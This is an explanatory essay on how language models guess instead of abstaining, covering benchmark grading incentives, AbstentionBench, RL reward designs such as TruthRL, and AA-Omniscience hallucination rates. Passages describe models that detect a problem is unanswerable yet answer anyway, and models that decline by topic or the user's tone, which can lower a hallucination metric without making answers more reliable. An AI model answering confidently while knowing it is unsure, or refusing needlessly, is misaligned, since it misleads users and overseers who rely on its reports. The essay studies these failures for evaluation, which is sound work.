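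Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. On three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The model failed to abstain, but comparing the replies would have revealed its uncertainty. Conversely, if a model writes "I don't know" ten times out of ten, semantic entropy is zero, and a monitor that treats agreement as confidence will classify the reply as a confident answer.

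Abstention can also lower a monitor's AUROC even as it reduces the number of wrong answers that reach users, because the errors that remain are mostly confident ones. Correcting the errors a model is unsure about can have the same effect.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model's best answer is right with probability $p$, and a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Answering scores $p$ on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing scores higher on average even when $p$ is as small as the 1 in 365 chance of guessing a birthday. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its rubric might still rank an honest "I don't know" below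 a passable reply with invented facts.

They propose charging $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, while declining still scores 0. The expected score for answering is then

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. For $t=0.75$, an error costs 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3). An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns $0.6-0.4\times3=-0.6$ on average, so the model should decline. At 90%, the average is $0.9-0.1\times3=0.6$, and it should answer. This is Chow's rule in different units. Compared with a right answer, declining loses 1 point and an error loses 4, so declining is a quarter as bad as an error and the threshold is 0.75.

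Kalai and colleagues want each question's instructions to state the confidence threshold $t$. Without it, a model has to apply one level of caution throughout, and no level is best for every grader's penalty for errors. With it, the same model can answer a question at $t=0.5$ and decline it at $t=0.9$, which they call behavioural calibration. An auditor can test for this by comparing accuracy and error rates at several thresholds, without seeing token probabilities or asking the model to state its confidence.

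Under RLVR with a reward of 1 or 0, declining an answerable problem earns 0, the same as answering it wrongly. Under GRPO, declining has a negative advantage in any group of sampled responses that contains a right answer, and a group without one produces no update. The reward can therefore reduce abstention on the problems used for training, but never increase it.

### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

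*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of abstention so far. It tests 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention, drawn from 20 datasets and mixed with answerable ones. The questions that call for abstention have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, have an answer that may have changed since the model's training, or leave out essential information. For example, nobody can work out a dog's dose from "5mg/kg" without knowing the dog's weight.

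To make unanswerable maths and science questions, the researchers copied problems from existing tests and deleted everything before the final question. A small Llama model classified each reply as abstaining or not, matching human labels 88% of the time. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

Two reasoning models, DeepSeek's R1 Distill and s1.1, had 24% lower recall on average than the instruct versions of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B on which they were respectively built. Recall here is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. It also fell on maths and science, the subjects that reasoning training is meant to improve, while s1.1's accuracy on answerable problems rose. In many cases the models invented the details missing from the questions. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens increased its accuracy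 further, but its recall stayed flat on one set of maths problems and fell on another.

The DeepSeek model learned by imitating R1's reasoning, so reward can't fully explain this behavior. If nearly all the solutions it imitated end in an answer, imitation alone would teach it to give one.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested successive stages of Tülu 3, which started from Llama 3.1. SFT and DPO mostly raised recall, and RLVR lowered it. One exception was questions with missing context, where recall dropped sharply during SFT, perhaps because the training data contained few such questions. When Luo and colleagues tested the calibration of token probabilities at the same three stages, they found that DPO clearly damaged it and RLVR did almost no further damage. An operator therefore can't infer a model's calibration from its readiness to abstain, or the reverse.

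Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect of reinforcement learning more directly. They built a set of maths problems that can't be solved because information is missing or ambiguous. Standard reinforcement training could reduce models' refusal rates by 80% or more. Making such problems 10% of the training data largely restored appropriate refusals, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. The improvement carried over to other maths problems and to factual questions.

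The refusals that came back must depend on recognising flawed problems, because so few of the problems are unsolvable. Suppose that one problem in ten is unsolvable, that refusing scores 1 on those and 0 on any other, and that the model solves half of the solvable ones. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would average 0.45 per problem by always answering and 0.1 by always refusing, so it would never refuse. Refusing has the higher expected reward only when the model can tell that a problem is more than one third likely to be unsolvable. However, a reward of this kind never favours declining a sound problem that is merely too hard for the model.

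Other evidence suggests that models often detect the flaw and answer anyway. When Kirichenko and colleagues let the judge read the reasoning along with the final answer, it found more expressions of doubt, although the final answers were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but don't abstain when it isn't. An overseer who can read the reasoning may catch some of these cases. But letting the judge read it also produced more false alarms, particularly for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work.

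A system prompt that described when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often when they should, without a significant rise in needless abstentions. This suggests that the models can already reason about uncertainty for at least some questions, because a few sentences of instructions can't give a model an ability it lacks. Kirichenko and colleagues still think that models are fundamentally unable to reason about uncertainty.

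All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are better evidence about training methods than about current products. The results also mostly concern questions that nobody could answer as asked, and a model that is good at spotting a missing detail can still guess when it fails to recall a fact.

### Paying for "I don't know"

*TruthRL* (2025) changes the reward so that declining scores better than a wrong answer. A wrong answer earns −1 and an abstention earns 0. If a right answer earns 1, the advantages (reward minus the group's average) for some invented groups of eight attempts are as follows:

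| Right, wrong, declined | Declining, 1-or-0 reward | Error, 1-or-0 reward | Declining, TruthRL reward | Error, TruthRL reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 6, 2 | 0 | 0 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 2, 4, 2 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 5, 1, 2 | −0.63 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.50 |

With a 1-or-0 reward, training treats abstaining the same as answering wrongly. With the three-level reward, training encourages abstaining when wrong answers to a question outnumber right ones, and discourages it when right answers outnumber wrong ones. In experiments, the 1-or-0 reward soon drove abstention to nearly zero, while the three-level reward kept it at a meaningful level. Even with the three-level reward, abstention became rarer over time in groups where at least one attempt was right. This needn't happen in every such group, as the middle row shows, so the fall probably came mainly from questions that the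 model usually got right.

This gives RLVR a way to teach abstention without using questions that nobody can answer. But an error penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of $t=0.5$, so the ideal model would answer any question it was more than 50% likely to get right. A hospital that wanted a 90% threshold would need a penalty of 9. A developer could vary the penalty during training and state it in each prompt, as Kalai and colleagues propose for tests. Rewards for calibrated confidence, such as RLCR and CSR, avoid the problem by letting the operator choose the threshold.

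### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, measures guessing on factual questions. The original version of its *AA-Omniscience* benchmark had 6,000 questions in six areas, including law, health and software engineering. In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy or were public, and added new ones. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

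$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{not attempted}}$$

which is the share of wrong answers among all replies that weren't fully correct. A model that never declined and never gave a partial answer would have a rate of 100%, however much it knew.

The newest figures, from November, are 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). In late October, the figures were 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

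All of these are post-trained commercial models, so frequent guessing isn't an inevitable result of post-training. The benchmark results don't show how each company trained its models. Google, for example, may have rewarded abstention, chosen different training examples or used some other method.

A higher rate also doesn't always mean more errors. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 40, for a rate of 10/50, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it had declined, it still makes 10 errors, but its rate rises to 10/30, or 33%. Something like this may explain part of the increase from Argon to Carbon, because Argon answered 48% of the questions correctly and Carbon 58%. It can't explain the whole increase, since wrong answers also rose, from about 2% of all questions to 5%.

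A model's rate also depends on which questions the benchmark includes. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Argon's rate at 15% and GPT-6 Astra's at 51% on the older set. A month later, on the revised set, their rates were 4% and 50%, respectively. Comparing rates from different versions of the benchmark therefore can't show whether a model has improved.

Which model is best depends on how heavily errors are penalized. The next table applies several penalties to the October figures. Opus's share of right answers follows from its published net score and hallucination rate. The column for a penalty of 1 shows the firm's own net score.

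| Model | Right | Wrong | Score, no penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 65 | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 58 | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 48 | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Opus leads when wrong answers carry no penalty, Carbon leads at penalties of 1 and 3, and Argon leads at 9. Excluding partial answers, about one in five of Opus's answers was wrong, compared with one in 14 of Carbon's and one in 24 of Argon's. An operator whose reviewers see only a sample of the answers would have far more errors to catch with Opus, though Opus would also give users more correct answers.

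Leaderboards have begun to change in the direction that Kalai and colleagues wanted. In the firm's main index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on this benchmark a weight of 10% and non-hallucination a weight of 5%. If non-hallucination means one minus the hallucination rate, a model with accuracy $a$ and hallucination rate $h$ gains from guessing on one more question only when

$$p>\frac{1}{2(1-a)+(1-h)}$$

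This threshold is 0.58 with Carbon's figures and 0.84 with Opus's, so a wild guess would lower either model's score. But the other 85% of the index comes from tests of other abilities, including a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, which Kalai and colleagues list among the benchmarks that give no credit for declining. Artificial Analysis also has a separate index for models that make decisions, which now includes multiple-choice questions from that exam with an option to decline.

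### Declining too much

A model can get a low hallucination rate by declining almost every question. A program that always replied "I don't know" would be useless but would score 0%. Artificial Analysis reported that MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the older question set, at 1%.

Argon's caution may have lowered its accuracy. On the older set it answered 50% of the questions correctly, five points fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, although Argon scored far higher on the firm's general index. It could have declined some questions that it would have answered correctly, or it could know fewer facts. An evaluator could find out by making Argon answer the questions it had declined. If it got 60% of them right, it would be too cautious for an operator whose threshold is 0.5, but if it got only 10% right, most of its abstentions were justified.

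Kirichenko and colleagues report that models generally abstained with high precision, meaning that most abstentions were on questions that called for them. But precision depends on how common such questions are. Suppose a model abstains on 60% of unanswerable questions and 5% of answerable ones. If half the questions are unanswerable, as in the maths and science sets made by duplicating problems, precision is 92%. If only 2% are unanswerable, as might happen in ordinary use, precision falls to 20%. Kirichenko and colleagues also count caveats and partial answers as abstentions, so their results don't separate useful hedges from flat refusals.

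For an overseer, needless abstention is worst when it follows the topic of a question instead of what the model knows. Imagine 1,000 questions, half of them medical, and a model that would get 80% of the answers right in every subject:

| How the model declines | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when it answers | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 800 | 200 | 0 | 80% | 100% | 60 |
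| Half of the medical questions, at random | 600 | 150 | 250 | 80% | 38% | 45 |
| 250 questions, including most of those it would get wrong | 700 | 50 | 250 | 93% | 17% | 65 |

In the middle row, the hallucination rate falls from 100% to 38%, but the answers users receive are no more reliable. If the operator passes declined questions to a person, that person gets 250 questions, 200 of which the model would have answered correctly, while 150 errors still reach users without warning. This problem shows up in the net score, which falls, but not in the hallucination rate.

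Some results in AbstentionBench are consistent with models abstaining based on the type of question. Abstention recall was nearly perfect on the Known Unknowns dataset and close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. "Nobody knows" is a familiar reply to some questions, but a medical case with a missing detail looks much like one a doctor could answer. Average recall was almost the same for Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters. On questions whose answers had changed since training, more accurate models tended to abstain less. These results don't prove that the type of question drives abstention, because the datasets also differ in how hard it is to notice that a question can't be answered.

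A user's tone could mislead an overseer in the same way. If a model declines when the user sounds hesitant and answers when the user sounds confident, its "I don't know" depends more on the user than on whether its answer would be right. Adding "consult a professional" to every medical reply is also uninformative, because the hedge accompanies right and wrong answers alike.

An operator can check whether tone affects abstention by asking the same questions in different tones and counting how often the model switches between answering and declining. The decision index already includes a related test of whether a model's decision stays the same when its options are moved or reworded. To check whether topic affects abstention, the operator can make the model answer a sample of the questions it declined and, for each subject, compare its accuracy on those with its accuracy on the questions it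 chose to answer. If the two are about the same within a subject, as in the middle row of the table, the model's abstentions in that subject don't help identify which of its answers are wrong.
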